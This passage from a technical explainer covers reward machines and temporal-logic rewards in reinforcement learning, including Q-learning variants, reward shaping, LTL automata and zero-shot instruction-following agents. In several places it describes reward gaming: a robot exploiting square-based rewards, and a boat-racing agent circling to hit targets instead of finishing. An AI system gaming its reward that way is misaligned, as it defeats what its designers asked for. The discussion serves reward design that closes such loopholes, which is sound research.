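| 2 | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 10 | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

The return is 0.35, as before. On the short route, the run fails on the third step:

| Step | Events | Machine state | Reward |
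|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | decoration | u₁ → end | 0 |

The machine also closes the two loopholes that came from rewarding the robot for standing on particular squares. If the robot walks straight to the office, the event "office" occurs while the machine is in u₀, so the machine stays in u₀ and the robot gets no reward. The robot also gets no reward for stepping on and off the coffee square.

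Success and failure lead to the same terminal state here and differ only in their reward. Some newer definitions allow separate accepting and rejecting states, such as the one in *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds machines from task descriptions in plain language. The original definition also assumes that the labelling function is always correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) is one attempt to drop that assumption.

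### How the reward becomes Markov again

The reward becomes Markov again once the agent sees the machine state as well as the robot's square. The product MDP has pairs ⟨s, u⟩ as its states, and its transitions and rewards are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

Once u is terminal, it stays the same and all further rewards are 0. Everything on the right-hand side depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, as the Markov assumption requires. The last step into the office now starts from one of two states, ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ or ⟨corridor, u₁⟩, each with its own row in the Q-table. Any policy has the same expected return in the product MDP as in the original task with its machine, so a policy that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other.

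A small reward machine increases the number of states only modestly. A grid of 12 by 9 squares has 108 states, and the office machine raises that to 216. By comparison, a table of whole histories would need over a million rows (4¹⁰) after ten moves.

The agent must be able to see u for this to work. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes an earlier system, RMLGym, that computed rewards from a history-tracking monitor but hid the monitor's state from the agent. The same action in the same environment state could therefore earn different rewards for reasons the agent couldn't see. Agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively once they could see the monitor's state.

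### What a finite machine can express

A general reward machine needs only one state to represent any Markov reward, because δᵣ(u₀) can be that reward function. A simple reward machine receives only events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* points out that it therefore can't reproduce even a Markov reward unless the labelling function has a suitable event for every place where the reward changes.

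Reward machines can express history-dependent rewards only if they depend on regular languages, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. Finite-state machines recognise exactly these patterns. Examples include "coffee and mail in either order, then the office", "patrol A, B, C and D again and again" and "never step on a decoration". A reward machine can express a reward if the reward requires distinguishing only finitely many such patterns.

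A reward machine with finitely many states cannot count without bound. Suppose a robot must visit square A some number of times, then B, and then visit C exactly as often as it visited A. There are eleven possible numbers of visits to A from 0 to 10, so a machine with ten states must be in the same state after at least two of them. From then on, it responds identically to whatever follows, so it will accept a wrong number of visits to C in one case or reject the right number in the other. If the designer knows that A will never need more than five visits, the machine can handle the task with a separate state for each count.

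An ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same machine state and step, so it cannot represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* extends the model to handle them.

### Counters, stacks and stored values

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine to get past the limit on counting. In the paper's version of the A, B and C task, each visit to A adds 1 to a counter, visiting B moves the machine to its second state, and each visit to C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches zero, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Two non-terminal states are enough however many visits the task requires. With two or more counters, such a machine can perform any computation a computer can.

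The extra power makes learning harder because the agent must also base its actions on the counter values. A Q-table needs a row for each combination of square, machine state and count.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent enters a maze, finds a treasure and must leave by retracing its path. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in. On the way out, the agent must reverse the move at the top of the stack, and the machine then removes that move. A machine with one stack is more expressive than a machine with one counter but less expressive than a machine with two.

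A full stack has even more possible contents than a counter has values, but in the maze the agent needs only the top entry to choose its next move. Varricchione and colleagues therefore let the policy see only the top few entries. An agent that saw just the top one learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares. Agents that saw the entire stack, or a counter encoding the entire path, learned it only in the smallest maze. A time limit on each episode also hurt the counter agent's results, because its enormous numbers were slow to update. On a counting task like the one with A, B and C, a counter agent did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack, and the researchers recommend choosing between a counter and a stack case by case.

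Donnelly and colleagues allow the machine to store values from the events it receives. A specification can then require a robot that has moved north by any distance to move south by the same distance next. Each stored value amounts to a different machine state, so the machine may have infinitely many states.

### Conditions on the raw state

Symbolic reward machines (2026) still have finite memory, but their transitions use formulas about the environment state, such as x ≥ 2 ∧ x < 3, instead of events. The designer therefore does not have to add a labelling function to the environment, which makes the method compatible with standard software.

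In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, agents with symbolic machines scored exactly the same as agents with ordinary ones when both used the same random seeds. This was expected because a labelling function that checks the same formulas would turn one kind of machine into the other. The advantage of symbolic machines is therefore convenience. Someone still has to know where the office is to write the formulas, unless the agent learns them too. The experiments also used only positions and velocities, for which formulas are easy to write, whereas a formula that recognises a coffee cup from camera pixels would be far harder.

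First-order reward machines, another recent variant, can need fewer states because their conditions can cover whole sets of objects. They still depend on a labelling function, according to the same 2026 paper.

### Q-learning on the product

In reinforcement learning, the agent normally can't see the reward function and has to discover it by trial and error. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide it, since a person usually wrote the function and could show it to the agent. They compare four ways to learn with a reward machine, three of which use its structure.

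The baseline is ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP. The table has an entry for each square, machine state and action, and a step from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with reward r changes one of them:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

The maximum again runs over the actions a′, and the term containing it drops out when the episode ends. This method converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, but it is inefficient. A robot that has crossed the building a thousand times without coffee has learned nothing about crossing it with coffee, because the two cases are stored in different rows of the table.

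### Counterfactual experiences

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) removes this waste. After each real step, the algorithm computes, for every machine state ū, what would have happened if the machine had been in that state:

ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′)

It then applies the same update to every one of these experiences:

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

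Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. The real experience has a reward of 0, but the synthetic experience for u₁ has a reward of 1, because the same step would have completed a delivery. If the learning rate α is 0.5 and the entry for that step in u₁ was 0, that entry rises to 0.5, so the robot starts learning the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

CRM still converges to an optimal policy because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves, so the observed s′ is a valid sample for every machine state ū. If a full cup made the robot slower, the designer would also have to include the cup in the environment state, or the synthetic experiences would be wrong. CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm (one that can learn from actions a different policy chose), such as Q-learning.

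Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), an earlier version of CRM, keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When the Q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates.

### Hierarchical options

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) breaks the task into subtasks. For each pair of connected machine states ⟨u, v⟩, it trains an option, a policy trained only to move the machine from u to v. The option receives the usual reward, plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves to v or a penalty r⁻ if it moves to a different state. In the grid experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0. All the options learn from every step, as in CRM.

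A high-level policy chooses which option to follow, and it makes a new choice when the machine state changes. If the option ⟨u, v⟩ ran for τ steps from s to s′ and collected a discounted reward of R, the high-level update is

q(s, u, v) ← q(s, u, v) + α [ R + γ^τ max q(s′, u′, v′) − q(s, u, v) ]

where u′ is the machine state when the option stopped, and the maximum runs over the options that start there. For a task that requires both coffee and mail, the high-level policy can learn to fetch whichever is closer.

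HRM often learns fast because each subtask is short, but it can miss the best route. Suppose the building has two coffee machines. The near one is 2 steps from the robot and 14 from the office, while the far one is 4 steps from the robot and 6 from the office. Going through the far machine takes 10 steps and has a return of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while going through the near one takes 16 steps and has a return of 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19. But the option for fetching coffee gets its bonus as soon as the robot has any coffee. The bonus is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the near machine and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the far one, so the option learns to go to the near machine.

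The high-level policy can choose to fetch coffee but not which coffee machine to use, since both cause the same transition from u₀ to u₁. More training doesn't change this. To offer that choice, the designer would have to give each coffee machine its own state in the reward machine.

### Shaping rewards from the machine

In the office task the robot gets no reward at all until it completes a delivery, which makes early learning slow. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. A careless choice can change which policy is best, as the payment for stepping on the coffee square did, but Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and changes the reward to

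r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone. They treat a simple reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any events happen at will, and repeat the following update until the values stop changing:

v(u) ← max [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

The maximum runs over all sets of events σ. For the office machine with γ = 0.9, u₁ has value 1 because a delivery is one transition away, u₀ has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the terminal state has value 0. The potential is minus the value, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ(end) = 0.

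| Transition | Original reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ → u₀, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| u₀ → u₁, picks up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| u₀ → end, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| u₁ → u₁, carrying coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| u₁ → end, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| u₁ → end, delivers coffee | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

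The robot now earns slightly more per step with coffee than without it, as intended. Oddly, it also earns 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration.

The optimal policy is nevertheless unchanged, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the robot does. Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts again, so only the first and last potentials remain. If discounting multiplies the reward on step k by 0.9ᵏ, as before, the total is always 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81:

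- A robot that breaks a decoration on step 1 receives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- A robot that picks up coffee on step 2 and breaks a decoration on step 3 receives 0.9 × 0.09 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1.0 ≈ 0.81.
- A robot that wanders for ever without coffee receives 0.09 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.81.

A robot that delivers the coffee on step 10 receives the same 0.81 and also 0.35 for the delivery, so delivering is still best. A repair that gave the bad ending a separate potential would violate the proof's requirement that all terminal states have the same potential. The proof also covers only the optimal policy. Early in training, when its estimates of later rewards are still poor, an agent could well favor the immediate 0.9.

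### The founding experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on two grid worlds, a simulation with moving balls and a simulated running robot. Even the baseline agents could see the machine state, so the experiments measure the benefit of using the machine's structure during learning. They don't compare agents with and without a machine.

In the office world, each agent had to learn four tasks, and the researchers ran 60 independent trials. CRM quickly reached optimal performance and did far better than Q-learning on the product. HRM was faster at first but settled on worse policies, as the coffee example suggests. When the agents had to learn only the hardest task, fetching both coffee and mail, CRM still performed best, but by a smaller margin. The gaps were much larger in a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, where the baseline made almost no progress. One of these tasks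 was to collect iron and wood in any order and then use a factory to make a bridge.

Another test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. The first task was to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent with CRM completed about 9 laps by the end of training and the agent with HRM about 6. The HRM agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot because its options did not account for the need to turn round, whereas the CRM agent learned to brake. The baseline, DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, was no better than random even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

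The researchers then designed a task to favour HRM, in which the robot had to run in one direction past a series of markers. HRM reached the last marker in under 90 steps. CRM needed about 120 in some runs and was unreliable, because imagining a different stage of the task rarely produced a reward that the agent hadn't already received.

Reward shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but not in the continuous environments. Both CRM and HRM take more computing time per step than the baseline.

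These results are good, but all the experiments gave the agents a correct reward machine and perfect event detectors. The method's inventors also ran the experiments themselves, on tasks that divide naturally into stages.

### Learning the environment only once

CRM reuses each experience for every machine state but still learns a separate set of values for each. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, go further with an algorithm called QR-Max, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. It relies on the fact that the product's transition probabilities split into two factors:

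P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(u′ | u, s′)

The first factor describes how the robot moves and is the same in every machine state, so the agent needs to estimate it only once. The second describes the machine's transitions, which are deterministic, so the agent can learn each one from a single observation.

Trapasso and colleagues counted the steps each method needed on a 12×9 office map before its policy was statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one, and averaged the counts over ten runs.

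| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| QR-Max, with full access to the machine | 3,125 |
| QR-Max, seeing only the current machine state | 24,222 |
| QRM | 225,140 |
| R-Max, an older model-based method, on the product | 272,080 |

A larger map had a coffee machine worth 1,000 per delivery and a nearer one worth 1. QRM kept choosing the nearer one for a long time and needed about 9.9 million steps, compared with 20,150 for QR-Max without full access to the reward machine. Most of that gap probably has little to do with reward machines, because R-Max needed only 82,000 steps. R-Max and QR-Max both treat untried actions as highly rewarding, which drives them to explore. QR-Max also splits its model in two, which accounts for the remaining factor of about four. The basic QR-Max algorithm works only for small, discrete environments, although an extension that groups continuous states did well on two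 simple test problems.

### Reward machines or neural memory?

An agent can also learn what to remember without a reward machine. A recurrent neural network updates an internal state at every step, and training can make it keep information that will matter later. If such networks worked well enough, designers could avoid building a reward machine.

Varricchione and colleagues compared the two approaches in a world of moving balls. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls, then go back through the list in reverse order, touching one of two other balls for each number depending on whether it was odd or even. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO. On the smaller map, the agent with a pushdown machine succeeded almost immediately, while the agent with a recurrent network improved but remained erratic. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine learned the task. The comparison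 somewhat favored that agent, however, because it could read the next ball to touch from the top of its stack. The recurrent agent had to discover that the order mattered, store it and recall it in reverse.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* gave its baseline agent a cruder form of memory than a reward machine, using the last 100 states as input to an ordinary network. This agent did worse than the agents with reward machines, even though 100 states should have covered everything the tasks required.

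In a fairer comparison, both agents learn their memory from scratch. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, trained a network structured like a reward machine to learn both the events and the transitions from experience. It generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks that included objects to avoid. This suggests that the structure is useful even when the events and transitions must be learned. But the evidence is limited because each task had only five runs, and the researchers gave the network the number of event types.

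The choice of neural memory may matter a great deal too. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested five kinds on a task in which the agent must find and remember an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back. With a reward only for success, all five solved between 14% and 20% of episodes. With an added bonus for exploring, the LSTM, a long-established recurrent network, reached only 17%, but two newer designs reached 56% and 63%. The study did not compare these agents with one that used a reward machine. But the recurrent agent in the ball-touching experiment used an LSTM and had no such exploration bonus, so its failure may be weak evidence of what the best neural memory could do.

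## How are temporal-logic requirements turned into rewards?

A designer usually draws a reward machine by hand, choosing its states and transitions. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer writes a formula instead, and software builds the machine from it. Assigning rewards to that machine is harder than it looks. Under one early scheme, the policy with the highest expected reward could violate the formula.

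### The language

LTL, which dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, describes infinite sequences of steps. At each step, the labelling function reports which events are true. A formula combines events using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it.
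- F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later step.

The office robot's requirements are short in this language:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety: never break a decoration | G ¬decoration |
| Reachability: get to the office at some point | F office |
| Ordering: get coffee, then go to the office | F (coffee ∧ F office) |
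| Ordering: stay out of the office until you have coffee | ¬office U coffee |
| Patrol: visit A and B again and again | GF A ∧ GF B |
| Persistence: eventually reach the charger and stay there | FG charger |

GF A means that the robot must visit A infinitely often. Swapping the two letters gives FG A, which requires the robot to eventually stay at A forever. People make this kind of mistake when writing LTL.

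### When finite runs are enough

Many tasks end. For these, a designer can use LTLf, a version of the logic for sequences of any finite length. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, give the example of an agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door, and must never touch lava. One way to write this is

(¬door U pickaxe) ∧ (¬door U gem) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬lava

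Software can translate any LTLf formula into a finite-state machine that ends in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. The machine can be enormous in the worst case but is often small. Giving the agent a reward of 1 when an episode ends in an accepting state turns it into a reward machine. LTLf is slightly less expressive than these machines. For example, no LTLf formula can check whether the robot visited A an even number of times, though a two-state machine can.

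LTLf is the wrong choice for specifying a patrol between A and B. On a finite run, GF A ("always eventually A") only requires the robot to be at A on the last step, since no later visit is possible. GF A ∧ GF B therefore requires the robot to be at both A and B on the last step, which is impossible if they are separate places.

### From formula to reward

Suppose the robot must patrol A and B for ever without breaking anything:

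GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬decoration

The first step is to translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine for infinite runs. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. (Some versions mark states instead.)

An automaton with three states is enough here. It starts in "seek A" and moves to "seek B" when the robot reaches A. When the robot then reaches B, the automaton returns to "seek A". This transition is accepting. If a decoration breaks in either state, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. Any other event leaves the state unchanged.

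The next step is to pair the automaton with the environment, as in the product MDP for reward machines. On a grid of 108 squares, the product has 324 states. As Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL*, programs rarely build the product explicitly. They update the automaton after each step and give the agent its state.

The last step is to pay a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. One run might go like this:

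| Step | Event | Automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | seek A → seek A | 0 |
| 2 | none | seek A → seek A | 0 |
| 3 | A | seek A → seek B | 0 |
| 4 | none | seek B → seek B | 0 |
| 5 | B | seek B → seek A (accepting) | 1 |
| 6 | decoration | seek A → failed | 0 |
| 7 onwards | anything | failed → failed | 0 |

The robot gets no reward for visiting B on step 1, but this does no harm because a robot that patrols forever will visit B again. After step 6, nothing the robot does can satisfy the formula or earn reward.

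### Why paying for acceptance can fail

Giving the agent a reward of 1 for each accepting transition can make it prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. A run collects infinitely many of these rewards exactly when it satisfies the formula, but the agent maximises an expected sum, which also depends on how quickly the rewards arrive. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of taking an accepting transition on every step and a 50% chance of never taking one. The first policy is certain to satisfy the formula, but its average reward is 0.1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the second.

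*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that patrols four corner rooms of the office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire dangles between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B via D and C and then retracing its steps. Or it can try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of being destroyed, and use the short loop from then on if it succeeds.

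If the four sides of the loop are equally long, the safe round covers six sides and the short one four. With a reward of 1 per round, the safe policy averages 1/6 ≈ 0.17 per side walked, and the risky one averages 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20. Raising the discount factor towards 1 doesn't help, because the risky policy has the higher long-run average. A fixed penalty for destroying the robot doesn't reliably help either, because the extra reward from the short loop eventually exceeds any fixed penalty as the discount factor approaches 1.

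An earlier scheme, proposed by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, had a further flaw. It translated formulas into Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs of transition sets (B, G). The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in G infinitely often and transitions in B only finitely often. Each pair had its own reward function, which rewarded transitions in G and penalized those in B. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy was certain to satisfy the formula, at least one of these reward functions would make only such policies optimal, given a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

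Hahn and colleagues disproved this with four rooms in a square. The robot starts in one corner, next to a red room and a green room, and the opposite corner is forbidden. It can rest, or it can move, in which case chance decides which of the two adjacent rooms it enters. The formula is

(FG red ∨ FG green) ∧ G ¬forbidden

The robot can satisfy this with certainty by moving once and then resting for ever. But red and green belong to different Rabin pairs. Under the reward for red, a robot that lands in the green room does best to leave and try again, although its next move is as likely to end in the forbidden room as back at the start. If both outcomes of every move are equally likely, its chance x of settling in the red room satisfies

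x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x

so x = 2/3. The reward for green has the same problem. Whichever reward function the designer picks, the optimal policy violates the formula in one run out of three.

### The repair

The 2018 paper replaced both the automaton and the reward. It uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have two parts. The initial part has no accepting transitions. At some point the automaton may jump to the final part, where every event leads to exactly one next state. Such an automaton exists for every LTL formula, including those like FG charger that no fully deterministic Büchi automaton can express.

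The jump is a guess about the future. For FG charger, the guess is that the robot will stay at the charger from now on, and the automaton rejects the run if the robot leaves. In later systems, the jump is an extra action the agent can take to change the automaton's state without moving the robot. In the four-room example, the agent can wait to see which room it lands in and then make the guess for that room, so one reward function works for both colours. Some other automata would require the agent to guess the outcome of future chance events, so only certain constructions of limit-deterministic automata are suitable for MDPs.

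Under the new reward, the run stops with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition, and the agent receives 1 if it stops. Otherwise the run continues. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so the expected return is the probability that the run eventually stops this way.

Suppose ζ = 0.99. A robot that patrols safely forever gets a chance at the reward each round and is certain to receive it eventually, so its return is 1 however long a round takes. A robot that tries to fix the wire before completing a round has a return of only 0.8, so the safe route is now better.

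A policy can still earn reward on a run that violates the formula. If the robot completes ten rounds and then breaks a decoration, its return is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. If a policy satisfies the formula with probability a, its return lies between a and a + (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its permanent pattern. The return therefore approaches a as ζ approaches 1.

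Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a threshold for ζ above which the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula. The threshold depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but learning can still fail in practice. In one test, the agent chose between a path with many accepting transitions that ended in failure and a path with none at first that ended in success. With ζ close to 0, Q-learning assigned both paths the same value after 20,000 episodes, and it distinguished them only with a high ζ. Across 21 small models with up to 122 states, a separate checking program, given the full model of each environment, confirmed the learned probabilities.

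The guarantee doesn't help if every round carries some risk of breakage, because every policy then satisfies the formula with probability 0 and counts as optimal. The approximate reward is more useful than the exact goal here because it still favors lower risk. With ζ = 0.99, a robot with a 1% risk per round has a return of about 0.50, while one with a 0.1% risk has about 0.91.

### What happens to the discount factor

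The proof requires an undiscounted reward, but most reinforcement learning software discounts rewards. With an ordinary discount factor, a short risky loop would again score higher than a long safe one.

One compromise is eventual discounting, a 2023 proposal by Voloshin and colleagues that discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps between them. Jackermeier and Abate give a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best satisfaction probability:

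shortfall ≤ 2 log(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail. If O is finite, the shortfall goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The disadvantage is that the agent has no reason to hurry. For F office, a robot that arrives after ten steps and one that arrives after ten thousand earn the same. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step in their own system and accept that it may give up some probability of success for speed. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) takes another approach to tasks that never end and uses average reward instead of a discounted sum.

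All these results establish which policy is optimal, but not how long an agent needs to find it. For most LTL goals, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy within a number of steps fixed in advance.

### Adding ordinary rewards

A formula alone can't express a preference for the robot to collect the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot. A reward machine can, but as the dangling wire shows, the agent may then give up the requirement for more reward. Omega-regular reward machines, introduced in 2023, combine the two. ("Omega-regular" describes the requirements that Büchi automata can check, which include all of LTL.) They have both numerical rewards and accepting transitions. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, then maximise the discounted reward among the policies that achieve this. This ordering is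 lexicographic, like the one for absolute bans, with a long-run requirement first.

When a temporal-logic requirement takes strict priority over reward, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each action a and nothing for b, but must choose b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing a fifty times and then b forever gives a return of about 9.95, compared with 10 for always choosing a. Switching to b one step later always earns slightly more, so policies that meet the requirement can get arbitrarily close to 10 but never reach it.

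This weakens a use that Hahn and colleagues suggest, which is fixing the boat-racing agent that circled to hit targets by requiring it to finish the race eventually. A near-optimal agent could still circle until the remaining rewards were negligible and then finish, so a deadline would be a better requirement.

To train the agent, the method converts the problem into one with ordinary rewards by splitting each run into two phases. In the first, the agent collects its numerical rewards, and after each step the second phase begins with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor. This random switch has the same effect as discounting. In the second phase, the agent can earn reward only through the lottery for accepting transitions, and a win gives f instead of 1. If f is large enough, satisfying the requirement always takes priority over the numerical rewards.

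The designer therefore has to choose a weight again, but this one is easier to set than the penalty for a broken decoration because any value above a threshold works. But the designer can't calculate that threshold without knowing the environment, since it depends on the gap between the best and second-best probabilities of satisfying the requirement. The experiments used values from 10 to 500. In the dangling-wire office, Q-learning found the safe patrol after 350,000 episodes, which took under three minutes.

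### Measuring how nearly a requirement is met

LTL works with events that either happen or don't. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with quantities that vary over time, such as distance or speed, and puts time limits on its operators. For example, the office robot might have to stay more than 0.5 metres from every decoration for the first 10 seconds and come within 1 metre of the office in the first 30:

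G[0,10] (distance to decoration > 0.5) ∧ F[0,30] (distance to office < 1)

Every STL formula has a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a simple comparison, the score is the margin by which it holds or fails. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the interval, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from decorations and eventually come within 1 metre of the office. If it comes no closer than 0.7 metres to a decoration and gets within 0.4 metres of the office, the margins are 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is 0.2. If it passes a decoration at 0.3 metres, the score is −0.2 or lower.

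Such a score shows a learning agent whether it is getting closer to satisfying the formula, which a reward for success alone does not. However, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, warn that maximising expected robustness is different from maximising the probability of satisfaction. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, while another scores 1 in 80% of runs and −1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.6, but violates the formula in 20% of runs, while the first never violates it.

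*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses the scores mainly to trigger transitions in a reward machine. During a run, the final score is unknown, so a monitor computes an interval that must contain it. If the robot has come within 0.7 metres of a decoration after 5 seconds, the distance part of the formula will score between −0.5 and 0.2. If it later passes a decoration at 0.3 metres, the upper end drops to −0.2, so a violation is certain and the machine can end the episode immediately.

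Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short time windows for these triggers, because the interval for a requirement that covers a whole episode gives little information until the episode ends. They also use STL to detect when an agent is stuck in unproductive behaviour and end the episode early. Their framework can run several machines in parallel and sum their weighted rewards, but the designer then has to decide again how much each requirement counts relative to the others.

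### Agents that follow new formulas

The methods described so far train an agent for one formula. If the office manager changes the patrol from A and B to A and C, the agent has to be trained again. Since 2021, researchers have built agents that take the formula as an input and can follow formulas that were not used in training.

LTL2Action, by Vaezipoor and colleagues (2021), rewrites the formula as the agent makes progress. After the robot picks up coffee, F (coffee ∧ F office) becomes F office. A neural network takes the remaining formula as input, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when nothing remains to be satisfied. The method handles only tasks that can be completed in finite time, which excludes an endless patrol.

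DeepLTL uses the automaton instead. In training, the agent learns to follow random sequences of instructions such as "reach blue while avoiding green, then reach yellow". It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Given a new formula, a program builds the automaton and lists the paths that visit accepting states infinitely often. The agent then uses its value estimates to pick the path that looks most achievable. For "reach green or yellow, and never enter blue", it can choose yellow if blue regions surround the green region.

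Jackermeier and Abate tested both agents on complex finite tasks. In a 7×7 grid of letters, DeepLTL succeeded in 97% to 100% of episodes, depending on the formula, compared with 41% to 79% for LTL2Action. In ZoneEnv, a simulation in which a robot drives between coloured zones, DeepLTL succeeded in 90% to 98% and LTL2Action in 14% to 93%. These figures may slightly overstate DeepLTL's performance. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) ran it on four of Jackermeier and Abate's letter-grid formulas, and it averaged 87%.

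Guo and colleagues found a more serious weakness in endless tasks. On three such tasks in ZoneEnv, with episodes ten times as long as in training, DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 13% to 39% of episodes, compared with 3% to 7% for their own agent, GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL pursues one subgoal at a time and is trained to treat the things to avoid as a hard constraint rather than a penalty to weigh against success. This is good evidence for keeping safety requirements out of the reward even when a formula defines them, although a simplified view of its surroundings also helped GenZ-LTL learn.

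An agent that looks only one subgoal ahead can make a later subgoal impossible to reach. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that required planning around this, GenZ-LTL, which looks one subgoal ahead, succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes. Their agent, StructLTL, looks at the whole sequence of subgoals and succeeded in 92% to 94%.

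DeepLTL also has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before it can act. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, avoid this with SemLTL, which builds each automaton state only when the agent reaches it. Each state carries formulas for what remains to be done, and the agent sees how each possible event would change them. Success rates on the letter grid show the difference, where "timeout" means that the agent had not chosen a single action after ten minutes:

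| Type of task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ordered targets, with different letters to avoid at each stage | 0.57 | timeout | 0.99 |
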